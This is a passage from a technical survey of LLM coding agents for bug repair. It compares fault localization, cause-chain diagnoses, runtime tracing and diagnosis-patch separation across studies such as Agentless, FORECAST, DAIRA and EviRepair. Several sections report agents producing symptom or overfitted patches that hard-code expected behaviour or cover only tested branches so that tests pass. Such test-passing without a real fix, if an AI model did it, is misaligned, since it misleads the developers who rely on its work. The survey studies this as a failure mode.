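In the fourth stage, the model writes each edit by quoting the old text and giving its replacement. Random sampling makes the patches differ. *OrcaLoca* (2025) combined a new localizer with Agentless's editing stage, and one of its configurations produced 40 patches, ten for each of four localization results. Agentless tests its patches with the project's existing tests and with reproduction tests that the model wrote from the issue, then picks the most common patch among those that do best.

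Each narrowing stage can discard the root cause. If the first list omits the file containing the date reader, no later stage will include it. The final selection may not expose the mistake, because a reproduction test written from the issue will probably print the page for 29 February and check only that nothing crashes.

AutoCodeRover, also from 2024, lets the model search the code instead of narrowing a list. It parses the source into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and offers commands such as finding a class or a method inside a class. The model chooses some searches, reads the code they return, and decides whether to search again. Starting from the page printer, it could look up the function that supplies the date to reach the date reader. The model then identifies the faulty locations, and a separate step writes the patch. If the project has a suitable test suite,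 AutoCodeRover can also use spectrum-based scores to guide the search.

Both pipelines performed well against freer agents at the time. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) compared public results on SWE-bench Verified, including four systems that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Estimated repair time for a person | Issues | Agentless | AutoCodeRover | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
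|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 70.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 72.7% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 42.5% | 38.3% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

Agentless produced patches that pass the hidden tests for about 51 percent of all 500 issues, compared with about 46 percent for AutoCodeRover, about 34 percent for SWE-agent and about 53 percent for OpenHands.

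Newer models have weakened the case for a fixed order of work. The best agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison resolved 79.2 percent of the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, and DeskCheck's stages did not improve results unless reasoning was compulsory. Agentless is now used largely to test localizers. According to Shi and colleagues, the effect of three recent methods on repair was measured by passing the locations they found to Agentless's editing stage.

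### Hints and hard limits

With soft binding, a pipeline gives the model writing the patch a location as a hint in the prompt, but the model may still edit any code. With hard binding, the model may change only the code at that location. Agentless comes close to hard binding because the model has to quote the text it replaces and receives only excerpts around the chosen locations.

For the date bug, the effect depends on which function the pipeline has located.

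| | The pipeline locates the date reader | The pipeline locates the page printer |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The agent probably starts at the cause, but it can still patch the page | The agent can trace the empty date back to its source, or simply skip empty dates |
| Hard limit | The agent cannot patch the page, but it can still repair the date reader badly | The agent cannot repair the date reader, so it can only patch the symptom |

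Whether the hard limit helps or harms depends largely on whether the location is right. If the limit confines the agent to the page printer, a patch that skips empty dates will pass the test that prints the page, and the pipeline will accept it. The crash site is also easy to choose, because the issue describes it, the stack trace ends there and Ochiai may rank it first.

Even when a hard limit confines the agent to the right function, it controls only where the agent edits. The agent could still make the date reader return 28 February whenever it receives 29 February. The page would no longer crash, but it would print the wrong date.

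Some bugs also need separate edits in more than one place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four coding agents on such bugs and checked whether each agent changed every file that the developers had changed. Codex did so for 75 percent of the bugs, Claude Code for 66 percent, Gemini CLI for 49 percent and Qwen Code for 40 percent. If a pipeline had limited the patch to the files these agents chose, it would have excluded at least one of the developers' files for 25 to 60 percent of the bugs, depending on the agent.

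Some of those cases would still have been solved, because a different repair can also be correct. Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs sometimes use locations that a single reference patch doesn't include. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) likewise reports that successful patches almost always change the right file but not necessarily the same function as the reference patch. Confining patches to particular files would therefore exclude fewer working patches than confining them to functions or lines, but would also leave more room for symptom patches.

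A developer could combine the two kinds of binding by letting the agent ask for a wider limit if it shows that the located code receives a wrong value. An agent confined to the page printer could log its input for 29 February, find no date there, and gain access to the function that supplied the input, but only if it knew that the input should contain a date.

### Right file, missing lines

A narrower limit requires a more accurate localizer. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had agents list the places to edit and compared the lists with the reference patches. The agents named 74.9 percent of the files that the developers had changed, but only 48.2 percent of the lines. Fewer than half of the lines they named were ones the developers had changed. Strictly confining patches to the listed lines would therefore have blocked more than half of the developers' line edits.

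*SWE-Explore*, a 2026 benchmark, measures how well agents find the code they need to read. It covers 848 issues from 203 open-source projects in ten programming languages. For each issue, the agent returns a ranked list of code regions, up to a fixed total number of lines, and writes no patch. The answer key comes from the code that strong models read during several successful repairs of the same issue.

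The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports that general coding agents found the right files but covered only 14 to 19 percent of the lines in the answer key. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent scored nearly the same, and the pattern remained when one agent ran with six different models. CoSIL, a localizer that searches a graph of the project's code, covered far more lines. AutoCodeRover's selections were precise but narrow, so its search still works as a filter but leaves out code that a repair may need.

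The answer key includes everything that successful runs converged on reading, such as callers and helper functions, so the low figure doesn't mean that agents miss four out of five faulty lines. An agent making a real repair can also go back and read more, but in a strict pipeline the patch writer has only what the localizer passes on.

The researchers also varied how much of this code a repair model could see. The Decoder reports that on the easier issues, most repairs failed when less than half of the important regions were visible, and the success rate jumped as that share rose from 50 to 75 percent. Irrelevant code did little harm once the important regions were visible. On harder issues, extra context made less difference.

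A pipeline can therefore restrict editing more than reading. Agentless restricts both, because its editing stage receives only excerpts. A safer design would reject edits outside the located code but let the patch writer read the whole project, so that it could at least detect a wrong location.

### Giving locations to agents that can search

In a fixed pipeline, locating faults more accurately can lead to better repairs. On SWE-bench Lite, *OrcaLoca* identified the functions changed in the reference patch 6.67 percentage points more often than Agentless 1.5. Combined with Agentless's editing stage, it resolved 41.0 percent of the issues, a gain of 6.33 points.

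Shi and colleagues found that giving a repair agent the output of a fault localization method rarely helped when the agent could search on its own. They tested six methods, three on SWE-bench Verified and three on the Java bugs in Defects4J, with agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Compared with the same agent without a location, pass@1 fell in 17 of the 18 combinations, by as much as 4.45 points, and rose by 0.40 points in the other. More accurate methods did not consistently produce larger gains.

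The agents did use the hints, starting their search at the suggested places and reaching relevant code sooner. When a hint was completely misleading, they could reassess it and often still found relevant code, which is the main advantage of soft binding. Accurate locations also reduced the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used during repair by up to 39.2 percent, but running the localizer often used more tokens than this saved.

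OrcaLoca was one of the six methods, so the difference between the two studies probably comes from what happens after localization. Agentless cannot recover code that its early stages missed, so a better localizer helps it. An agent with search tools can find much of that code anyway. But the studies also used different models, and newer models may need less help.

### Ruling out locations by running the patch

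In the experiments so far, the location is chosen before the agent has tried anything. Mohsin and colleagues compared this with a search that uses evidence from failed attempts, on the same model, framework and 500 issues as in their preamble experiments. In the first procedure, the agent ranked likely locations in advance and the framework allotted one attempt to each. In the second, the framework banned an edit once running the code gave evidence against it, and in the third it banned the whole location. The baselines were two versions of plain repeated attempts, called blind retry and independent retry.

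| Procedure | Issues resolved | Distinct locations per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts committed to sites ranked in advance | 210 (42.0%) | 2.46 |
| Blind retry | 213 (42.6%) | not reported |
| Ban on failed edits | 217 (43.4%) | 1.84 |
| Independent retry | 221 (44.2%) | not reported |
| Ban on ruled-out locations | 225 (45.0%) | 1.86 |

Committing attempts in advance took the agent to the most locations but resolved the fewest issues. Banning ruled-out locations resolved the most, but only four more than independent retry, which is too few to show that the bans caused the improvement. Removing location bans from a larger search lowered its total from 264 resolved issues to 256.

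The framework runs the agent's reproduction script with and without the patch to decide whether to ban a location. If the script passes both times, the patch made no difference to the behaviour being tested, and the framework bans the location. If the script still fails with the patch in place, the framework attributes the failure to the edit and keeps the location open. It also keeps the location open if the agent edited a different file instead.

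But a script that passes without the patch hasn't reproduced the bug, so the script may be at fault rather than the location. Mohsin and colleagues note this possibility in their code comments, but in the prompt for the next attempt they tell the agent that execution has shown a fix at those locations does not resolve the issue. The agent may still return to a banned location if it explains why the earlier attempt failed and how the new one differs.

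This test also cannot rule out a location where a symptom patch succeeds. If the agent makes the page skip empty dates, a script that prints the page for 29 February will fail without the patch and pass with it. The framework treats that result as strong evidence for the patch and stops searching. The bans redirect an agent whose edits have no effect, but a symptom patch has the effect that the script checks.

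### Patches that fail in the right place

Many failed patches change the right file. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, about 80 percent of failed patches on SWE-bench Lite, and about 60 percent on Verified, changed the file that the developers had changed. To measure how often knowing the location is not enough, researchers can give a system the true location and count the patches that still fail.

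*Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the true fault locations to Agentless and two other pipelines, KGCompass and ExpeRepair, for all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. It put the files and line ranges from each reference patch ahead of the pipeline's own candidates, without revealing the replacement code. All three solved more issues with the true locations, but each still solved fewer than half.

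Some of these failures may come from the way the pipelines present the location. The true lines were added to each pipeline's own candidates, so the prompt could still include incorrect locations. When Zhao and colleagues used a common prompt format for all three pipelines, the gains for KGCompass and ExpeRepair remained large, while the result for Agentless depended more on how the prompt was built. Sampling ten patches per issue solved more issues, but the benefit soon levelled off.

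Li and colleagues gave SWE-agent the true edit locations and told it to trust them completely. They compared this with four other kinds of information, again taken from the benchmark's answers:

- the fail-to-pass tests
- the chain of function calls that leads to the fault
- the functions that the correct patch calls
- the pass-to-pass tests

All five kinds of information helped the agent. The location ranked second on SWE-bench Verified, after the fail-to-pass tests, but fourth on the newer SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro, ahead of only the pass-to-pass tests. With all five, the agent resolved at least 97 percent of the issues, so the models were capable of fixing most of the issues they failed to resolve with the location alone. That figure is an upper bound, though, because the hidden tests specify exactly what the patch must do.

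None of these results shows whether the passing patches repaired the cause. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a study of Linux kernel crashes, comes closer because it counts both the patches that stop the crash and those equivalent to the developers' fix. When mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro was told which files the developers had changed, the share of crashes it stopped fell from 75.03 to 69.35 percent, while its rate of equivalent patches rose from 15.29 to 17.17 percent.

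The lower crash score could therefore reflect a better set of patches. Without the true files, the agent was free to stop more crashes by changing code elsewhere, and some of those changes may have been symptom patches. The shift is small, however. Even with the right files, at most about a quarter of the patches that stopped a crash were equivalent to the developers' fix, though the others aren't necessarily wrong.

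A manual check of another system, described in *EviACT* (2026), found a smaller problem. Two researchers examined 100 patches that had passed all the tests. They judged 78 correct and 12 overfitted, and were undecided on ten. The overfitted patches hard-coded the expected behaviour, weakened the program's logic or covered only the branch that the tests ran. An agent can do any of these inside the correct function, so limiting where it can edit would not prevent them.

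A model that knows where a bug is may still need to know its cause. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the true locations with and without a description of the bug's cause. The locations could help more when the issue contained few clues about where to look, and adding the cause could raise the success rate further.

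## What a diagnosis must contain for the fix to follow it

In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) measured how much an account of the failure helps a repair agent, then removed parts of the account to see which ones the agent needs. Their system, FORECAST, compares a program's passing and failing runs and adds the differences to the issue before the agent starts. It does this without a language model, so the account lists only what the program did while the tests ran.

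### From test runs to a cause chain

FORECAST needs a failing test and some passing tests that run part of the same code. It adds commands to the program that record, during each test, which conditions held, how values compared, what functions returned, and where the program set and later used each variable. Smytzek and colleagues call these observations "features".

A feature can separate failing runs from passing ones when a spectrum-based score cannot. In the program that crashes on 29 February, the date reader scored low because passing tests also run it. But it returns nothing only in the failing run, so that feature identifies the failing run.

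FORECAST merges the runs into a single tree of function calls and compares them at every call that both passing and failing runs make. At each call, it keeps the feature that best separates the two groups, or a combination of features if that does better. It also records any function that only failing runs call. Every candidate gets a score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

score = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

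Here a and b are the numbers of failing observations with and without the feature, and c and d are the same numbers for passing observations. The score is 1 if every failing observation has the feature and no passing one does, and 0 if the feature is unrelated to failure. FORECAST normally drops candidates below 0.6 and keeps at most the ten strongest. The remaining candidates, listed in order of execution, form the cause chain.

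Smytzek and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that evaluates arithmetic expressions. Line 19 of its file `arithmetic.py` adds where it should subtract, so 2 - 3 gives 5. Seven tests pass and two fail, one of which evaluates 2 * (1 - 1). FORECAST finds 19 candidates, and four reach the threshold.

| Step | What happens in the failing run | Score | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parser checks for a plus sign and doesn't find one | 0.61 | The parentheses contain a subtraction |
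| 2 | The function `parse_add_sub()` returns something other than None | 0.61 | It returns a subtraction object |
| 3 | The multiplication evaluates a subtraction, which no passing run does | 0.66 | The second factor is 1 - 1 |
| 4 | The multiplication uses its left operand directly | 1.00 | The left operand is the plain number 2 |

One of the two failing tests makes this call and none of the seven passing tests does, so the score in step 3 is (1 × 7 − 1 × 0) / √(2 × 7 × 1 × 8), or 0.66.

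The chain leads to the method that contains the fault but doesn't identify line 19. The test 1 - 0 also runs that line, and it passes because adding zero gives the same result as subtracting it. Step 4 has the highest score but is unrelated to the bug. It appears because a passing test that also multiplies, (1 + 2) * 3, has a sum on the left instead of a plain number. Another passing test, such as 2 * (1 + 1), would probably have removed it.

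As step 4 shows, the items in a cause chain are correlations. Proving that one of them causes the failure would require changing the program's state during a run and checking whether the failure disappears, which FORECAST does not do. It also does not show that each item causes the next. A cause chain is therefore evidence for a diagnosis, and the agent still has to work out where the state first becomes wrong.

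FORECAST appends the chain to the issue under the heading "Failure Diagnosis", with the file, line and score of each item. It gives the agent no instructions on how to use the chain and does not limit where the agent can edit.

### Five agents with and without the chain

Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, using five systems and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. Four of the systems appeared in earlier sections. The fifth, RepairAgent, writes down hypotheses about a bug and revises them as it runs tests. For each model, every system attempted each issue once with the chain and once without it, for 6,000 attempts in total.

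| System | Haiku 4.5, issue only | Haiku 4.5, issue and chain | Qwen3.5, issue only | Qwen3.5, issue and chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| All attempts | 48.5% | 70.9% | 31.2% | 56.1% |

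These figures are the shares of issues resolved, meaning the patch passed the hidden tests. All ten gains are statistically significant. When the researchers repeated some of the runs, every run with the chain resolved significantly more issues than every run of the same system without it.

The gains need a large qualification because FORECAST built the chains from the same tests that decide whether a patch counts as resolved. Three of the five systems are never shown those tests, so the chain could help simply by passing on information from them. Li and colleagues had already found that the fail-to-pass tests were the most useful hint on SWE-bench Verified.

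Access to the tests does not seem to explain the whole gain. RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover run these tests whether or not they receive a chain, and both improved when they did. RepairAgent improved the most, but its 89.3 percent can't be compared with the other systems' results because it could check its patches against the tests used to score them.

FORECAST needs a failing test to start, so if an issue comes without one, someone has to write it. Smytzek and colleagues did not build chains from model-generated tests. They note that fault localization and repair already work less well with user-provided tests than with the tests that accompany a developer's fix.

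### Which parts of the chain the agents need

To find out what made the chain useful, the researchers replaced it with other information and ran Qwen3.5 again. The clearest results come from mini-SWE-agent, which has no other access to the developers' tests. In the table, 0 percent is the agent's result with the issue alone and 100 percent its result with the full chain. Both are averages over three runs, and each of the other versions ran once.

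| What the agent received besides the issue | Issues resolved | Share of the chain's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 0% |
| The chain of another issue in the same project | 119 | 1% |
| Only the locations named in the chain | 125 | 9% |
| The ten methods with the highest spectrum-based scores | 126 | 10% |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | 40% |
| The items of the chain in random order | 150 | 40% |
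| The full chain | 198.3 | 100% |
| The full chain, the failing tests and their output | 234 | 144% |

Locations alone helped little, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a searching agent rarely benefits from them. Most of the chain's benefit came from the conditions, values and calls it attached to those locations. The pattern was the same with RepairAgent, where locations alone produced 12 percent of the gain and the items in random order produced 37 percent.

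Order mattered, even though a scrambled chain contains the same facts. For the date bug, the facts might be that the date reader returned nothing and that the page printer received nothing. The right order shows that the value was missing before the page printer ran, but without that order, either function could be the source. The researchers also replaced "LEADS TO" between the items with "THEN", which made no significant difference, so the agents weren't just responding to a claim of causation.

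The chain and the test output worked better together than either did alone, probably because an agent needs both to recognize where a value first becomes wrong. An assertion message often gives the value the test expected, and the chain shows how the run arrived at a different one.

A chain taken from another issue neither helped nor did detectable harm. This is only partly reassuring, because a chain about another part of the project may be easy to recognize as irrelevant. Smytzek and colleagues did not test a chain that describes the right failure but leads to the wrong conclusion, which would be harder to dismiss. For the date bug, such a chain might begin at the page printer and leave out the date reader.

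### Chains that miss the fault, and patches that pass anyway

The chain's benefit did not come from revealing the fix. Only 166 of the 300 chains (55 percent) named a file that the developers had changed, and only 37 named a line within the developers' patch. The researchers looked for chains that might reveal the new behaviour and found four with a suspicious condition or value, but none stated the fix.

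Chains that named none of the files the developers changed helped almost as much as the others. With Haiku 4.5, the resolution rate rose by 20.7 percentage points on issues with such chains, compared with 23.7 points on the rest. With Qwen3.5, the gains were 22.8 and 26.6 points. An agent can evidently use an account of the failing run to find a fault that the account doesn't mention. A framework also should not confine the patch to the files in the chain, because in 134 of the 300 issues that would have excluded every file the developers changed.

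One of the researchers compared samples of the patches that passed the tests with the developers' own patches. Of 50 patches by mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, 43 behaved like the developers' patches, and the other seven missed part of what the developers intended. Of 50 by RepairAgent with Haiku 4.5, 45 behaved like the developers' patches. The researcher knew which patches came from runs with a chain, so the judgments may be biased.

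The same check suggests that the chain increased the number of repairs without making each passing patch more likely to be correct. Of the issues in the two samples, mini-SWE-agent also resolved 30 without the chain, and RepairAgent resolved 26. On these issues, mini-SWE-agent produced 24 correct patches with the chain and 25 without it, while RepairAgent produced 24 with it and 22 without it. These numbers are too small to reveal a modest difference, and they don't show whether the agents acted on their diagnoses.

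However, 48 attempts failed with the chain on issues that the same system had resolved without it. In 15 of these, the agent fixed only part of the problem, such as one of two affected methods. In another 13, it produced no patch. In eight, it changed the right place incorrectly, and in seven, it changed a different place from the developers. Three failed only because of an unreliable test. The chains in these 48 attempts named a file that the developers had changed about as often as chains did overall, so naming the wrong file does not explain the failures.

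### Tracing a failure without the developers' tests

An agent can also collect evidence about a failure by running scripts it writes. *DAIRA* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) adds a tool to SWE-agent that traces these scripts. While a script runs, the tool records function calls, return values and exceptions, and the agent can limit the recording to certain functions and modules. A language model then turns the recording into a report with a call tree, the roles of the main functions and a prose summary. Under DAIRA's instructions, the agent must trace and diagnose the failure before editing.

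The issue SymPy-17630 shows what such a trace can add. SymPy can multiply and add block matrices, which are built from smaller matrices. In this bug, a block that should have been a matrix of zeros became the plain number 0 partway through a calculation. The number has no rows or columns, so a later step that needed them could crash.

The unmodified SWE-agent patched `blockmatrix.py`, where the crash occurred, to turn plain zeros back into matrices. This stopped the reported crash but left the code that produced the zeros unchanged. DAIRA ran three traces. The first showed a zero matrix becoming a plain 0 during the calculation, the second showed that `MatAdd.doit()`, the routine that adds matrices, returned the 0, and the third showed how that routine built the value. DAIRA then changed `matadd.py` so that a sum of matrices equal to zero stays a matrix.

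In this case, the agent followed a wrong value back to where it first appeared, as the second step of the root-cause preamble requires. The trace made this possible by showing which functions SymPy called. Reading the source would not show this, because SymPy chooses many of them at runtime.

On SWE-bench Verified, DAIRA raised the share of issues resolved from 65.4 to 74.2 percent with DeepSeek V3.2 and from 73.6 to 79.4 percent with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Liu and colleagues also compared DAIRA with the baseline on issues where both had modified the same files, to separate better repairs from better searching.

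| Model | SWE-agent | DAIRA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.17% | 79.13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.23% | 80.86% |
| Qwen-3-Coder Flash | 53.72% | 54.44% |

The gain that remains with the files held constant suggests that the reports helped the agent decide what to change. This evidence is modest because the gain nearly disappears with the weakest model, and two agents can edit different functions in the same file. The comparison also leaves out cases like SymPy-17630, where the trace led the agent to another file.

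Raw traces were almost useless. With DeepSeek V3.2, DAIRA resolved 65.8 percent of the issues when it received the recordings without the reports, which was barely more than SWE-agent and less than the 68.2 percent it resolved when it followed the same instructions with no tracing. As with the scrambled chain, the agent needed the relevant facts selected and arranged for it. DAIRA uses a language model for this, which may misdescribe what the program did. FORECAST's output can include irrelevant events, but not ones that never happened.

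### When the diagnosis is false

Agents often misunderstand the code even when they can run it. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of regression bugs (faults introduced by changing working code), attributes 44.07 percent of failed repairs to a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the correct fix was to replace a command that closed the output with one that flushed it, writing out any waiting data. But the failing test was called `leftInputUnclosed`, and the name led the model to delete the command that closed the input or make it conditional.

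Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, examined such mistakes claim by claim. They ran mini-SWE-agent with four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes, producing 400 trajectories. A language model split the agents' reasoning into separate, checkable statements, about 191 per trajectory. Another agent compared each statement with the original code, the task and the libraries' documentation.

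At least 9.6 percent of the statements were false. Agents were wrong more often about the code than about the task. The checking agent rejected 13.5 percent of their statements about how existing code behaved and 14.7 percent of those about what a fix would achieve, compared with 5.5 percent of those about requirements. The errors were usually about what a function or file did, not whether it existed.

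Most false statements did no damage, and 96.7 percent of the trajectories that resolved their task contained at least one. Sometimes the patch didn't depend on the false statement, and sometimes the agent found its own mistake. For example, Qwen3.8 assumed that the Qt library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, but corrected the assumption after one of its checks failed.

Other false statements ended up in the patch. For each of the 188 patches that failed the tests, one of the researchers wrote the further edits needed to make it pass and searched the agent's reasoning for false statements behind the defects. There was at least one in 127 cases (67.6 percent), and there were 182 in all. In one case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to stop ordinary users of the forum software NodeBB from creating certain reserved tags. It wrote "Probably exact" about whether the check should be case-sensitive.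 But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so a user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

Wang and colleagues then replayed each failed trajectory until just before submission, corrected one false statement, and asked the agent to revise its patch.

| Result of correcting one statement | Replays (of 182) |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed the defect linked to the statement | 162 (89.0%) |
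| The patch passed more tests than before | 34 (18.7%) |
| The patch resolved the task | 21 (11.5%) |

The agents' revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. Few tasks were resolved, partly because many patches had other defects and partly because the tests didn't check some of the repaired behaviour, including the NodeBB loophole. Even correcting every linked statement in a trajectory at once resolved only 22 of the 188 failed attempts. Measuring only the pass rate would therefore have missed most of the improvement, just as it can miss that a patch fixes only a symptom.

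Wang and colleagues conclude that the false statements caused the defects. The replays support this, but they show more directly that an agent acts on a true statement when given one. A correction about how NodeBB stores tags nearly tells the agent what to change, so the agent might have fixed the defect even if its original statement had only justified an edit it would have made anyway. The researcher who linked a statement to a defect also judged whether the agent had repaired it.

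In the other 61 failed attempts, the researchers found no false statement directly linked to a defect. Some of these agents had reasoned correctly and then made a mistake while editing. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, planned to move several functions into a new file, but it deleted one from the old file and never added it to the new one. Checking the patch against the plan could have caught this mistake. The NodeBB patch would have passed the same check because it did exactly what the agent had decided.

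*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of errors in repairs by language models, also separates identifying the root cause from turning it into a suitable repair, and concludes that the two together are the main challenge. Some of the patches it describes changed the right place in roughly the right way but used the wrong condition or added a needless special case.

### Binding an agent to the wrong cause

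When a patch is bound to its diagnosis, it follows a false diagnosis as closely as a true one. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Each model received a bug report, an explanation of the cause and a repair plan, then wrote the code in a single response. Skarich deliberately made the explanation, the plan, or both wrong, using plausible misunderstandings of how the software works.

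Both tasks were synthetic additions to real Python packages. In PersistQueue, which stores a queue on disk, the program had to claim several items at once or none of them. In the other task, a shortest-path search based on Dijkstra's algorithm had to record where each path began, because some connections were open only to paths from certain starting points. The table gives the share of patches that failed.

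| Task | Wrong explanation, correct plan | Correct explanation, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| PersistQueue | 21.9% | 54.7% |
| Dijkstra | 53.4% | 83.0% |

A wrong plan did much more damage than a wrong explanation. After Skarich gave both conditions the same mix of mistakes and models, the difference was 32.2 percentage points for PersistQueue and 28.9 for Dijkstra. When the plan was already wrong, a wrong explanation added only 6.3 points for PersistQueue and 2.2 for Dijkstra, and the Dijkstra figure could easily be due to chance.

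The planted mistake often reappeared in the code's behaviour. In one false account of PersistQueue, setting each claimed item back to "ready" after an error was equivalent to undoing the whole operation. In fact, another program using the queue can briefly see the items as claimed. Of the 25 patches written from a plan based on this idea, 23 failed only the checks on what other connections could see.

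These results suggest that an explanation has little influence on the patch unless it commits the agent to particular changes. "The save routine stores a screen-specific DPI" leaves the edit open, while "store the original DPI in `__getstate__`" nearly determines it. But the more exactly a diagnosis determines the edit, the harder it is for the agent to avoid repeating a mistake in the diagnosis. Skarich's models wrote code from a supplied plan without exploring a repository, so an agent that can run the program may be less likely to follow a wrong plan. The effect also varied widely between models, and for one model on PersistQueue it slightly reversed.

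A simple calculation shows when binding would pay off. Let p be the share of bugs that an agent diagnoses correctly. Suppose that binding raises the success rate on those bugs by g percentage points and lowers it on the others by h. Binding then improves the overall rate only if

p × g > (1 − p) × h

If p is 0.6, g is 10 and h is 20, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8, so the agent resolves fewer issues with binding than without it. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured g and h for a coding agent. But h is probably above zero, because agents sometimes recover from a false belief, as Qwen3.8 did, and a strict rule could stop them from acting on the correction. Part of h may not be a real loss, because some patches that pass despite a wrong diagnosis only treat the symptom, and a project may be better off without them.

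Relying on the agent to repair the damage afterwards is risky. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) tested whether code models follow incorrect instructions and whether they can later undo the results. According to Skarich's summary, incorrect instructions can corrupt what the code does in ways that the models' later repairs do not fix.

It is safer to catch a mistake in the diagnosis before the agent has to commit to it. Another agent could review the diagnosis, but the framework can also test parts of it by running the program. For NodeBB, the agent could have stored a tag in capitals and looked at the result. If the result contradicts the diagnosis, the framework should drop that commitment and let the agent start again from the new evidence.

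## Separate agents for diagnosis and for patching

When a single agent diagnoses and repairs a bug, its diagnosis is often one paragraph in a long history of file listings, test output and abandoned ideas. By the time the agent edits the code, it may have forgotten the diagnosis, or it may change the diagnosis to suit an easier edit. Developers can instead have one agent investigate the failure and write down what it found, and another agent edit the code starting from that record. Both agents usually run the same language model, with different instructions and material to read.

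Separating the two agents can help tie the patch to the diagnosis. The patching agent did not write the diagnosis, so it cannot have made it up to justify its edit. A third agent can also compare the finished patch with the recorded diagnosis.

Aider, an open-source coding assistant, introduced a simple version of this split in 2024. In its architect mode, one model describes a solution in prose and an editor model turns the description into file edits. The aim was to let strong reasoning models focus on the problem without having to follow a strict editing format. The architect doesn't have to name a cause, so it may only describe how to hide the symptom.

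### What the record contains and who may change it

The record could range from a file name to a complete plan for the edit. Smytzek and colleagues found that locations alone gave agents about a tenth of the benefit of a full cause chain, so a useful record also has to describe what goes wrong at each location. Skarich found that models tend to follow a supplied plan even when it is wrong. Including evidence in the record gives the patching agent a chance to notice the mistake.

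Developers also have to decide whether the patching agent may change the record. If it can't, it has to work on the stated cause even when that cause is wrong. If it can rewrite the record freely, it can adjust the diagnosis to fit its patch, just as a single agent can. A compromise is to let it send the record back with evidence against the diagnosis. If the recorded cause was Matplotlib's display code, the patching agent could send back a printout showing that the reloaded figure has the wrong DPI before any display code runs.

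Finally, someone has to check the patch against the written diagnosis. The patching agent could do this, but Mohsin and colleagues found that an agent auditing its own patch usually leaves it unchanged. A separate reviewer is less committed to the patch, although the patching agent's arguments may persuade it if it reads them. A reviewer that has the diagnosis doesn't need those arguments, and it doesn't have to guess the cause from the issue, as SIADAFIX's basic checker did.

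### How EviRepair builds a diagnosis

*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses separate agents for all these jobs. The system repairs security vulnerabilities, starting from a report that may describe the suspected flaw only in words.

A coordinating agent reads the report, explores the code and forms hypotheses. Each one names a type of vulnerability, an entry point for an attacker's input, and a sink, the sensitive operation that the input might reach. Three other agents then collect evidence in parallel, without seeing one another's findings:

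- The reachability analyzer checks whether an attacker's input can travel from the entry point to the sink, and how the program transforms it on the way.
- The vulnerability reproducer writes a script that triggers the flaw, along with a check that distinguishes vulnerable behaviour from safe behaviour. It runs both on the original code.
- The boundary analyzer works out which inputs the repaired program must block and which legitimate uses it must still allow.

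A consistency reviewer then decides whether the findings are reliable, partly by rerunning the script and the check. The findings must all concern the same vulnerability and together cover the claims in the report. The reviewer must not treat agreement among the agents as evidence, which is sensible because they run the same model and can make the same mistake. The reviewer also must not confirm a claim that only the report supports.

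The reviewer's prompt lists several ways a reproduction script can mislead. A script might print "PASS" when it has demonstrated the flaw, which a later agent could read as meaning the program is safe. A script might also contain its own copy of the vulnerable code, so patching the project would not change the result. When the reviewer finds a problem, it describes the conflict and the missing evidence, and the coordinator sends only the responsible agents back to work. This repeats until every check passes or the budget runs out.

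The coordinator turns the accepted findings into a record called the vulnerability model, which has five fields. The NodeBB bug from the previous section, which let users create a reserved tag by typing it in capitals, illustrates what the fields might contain, although Shi and colleagues did not test EviRepair on it.

| Field | What it records | On the NodeBB bug |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Where the flaw is and how it works, with evidence | The check compares the tag as typed, but NodeBB stores it in lower case |
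| Attack path | The route from the attacker's input to the sensitive operation | The user types "LOCKED", the check accepts it, and NodeBB stores "locked" |
| Runtime oracle | A script that triggers the flaw, and a check that tells vulnerable from safe | An ordinary user submits "LOCKED", and the script looks for "locked" among the stored tags |
| Security boundary | Inputs that the program must block, including variants | "locked", "Locked" and "LOCKED" from ordinary users |
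| Preserved behaviours | Legitimate uses that must continue to work | Ordinary users can still create other tags |

In the full format, the coordinator also marks the root cause as supported, hypothesized or unknown, and can list contradicting evidence and alternative explanations.

### How EviRepair ties the patch to the record

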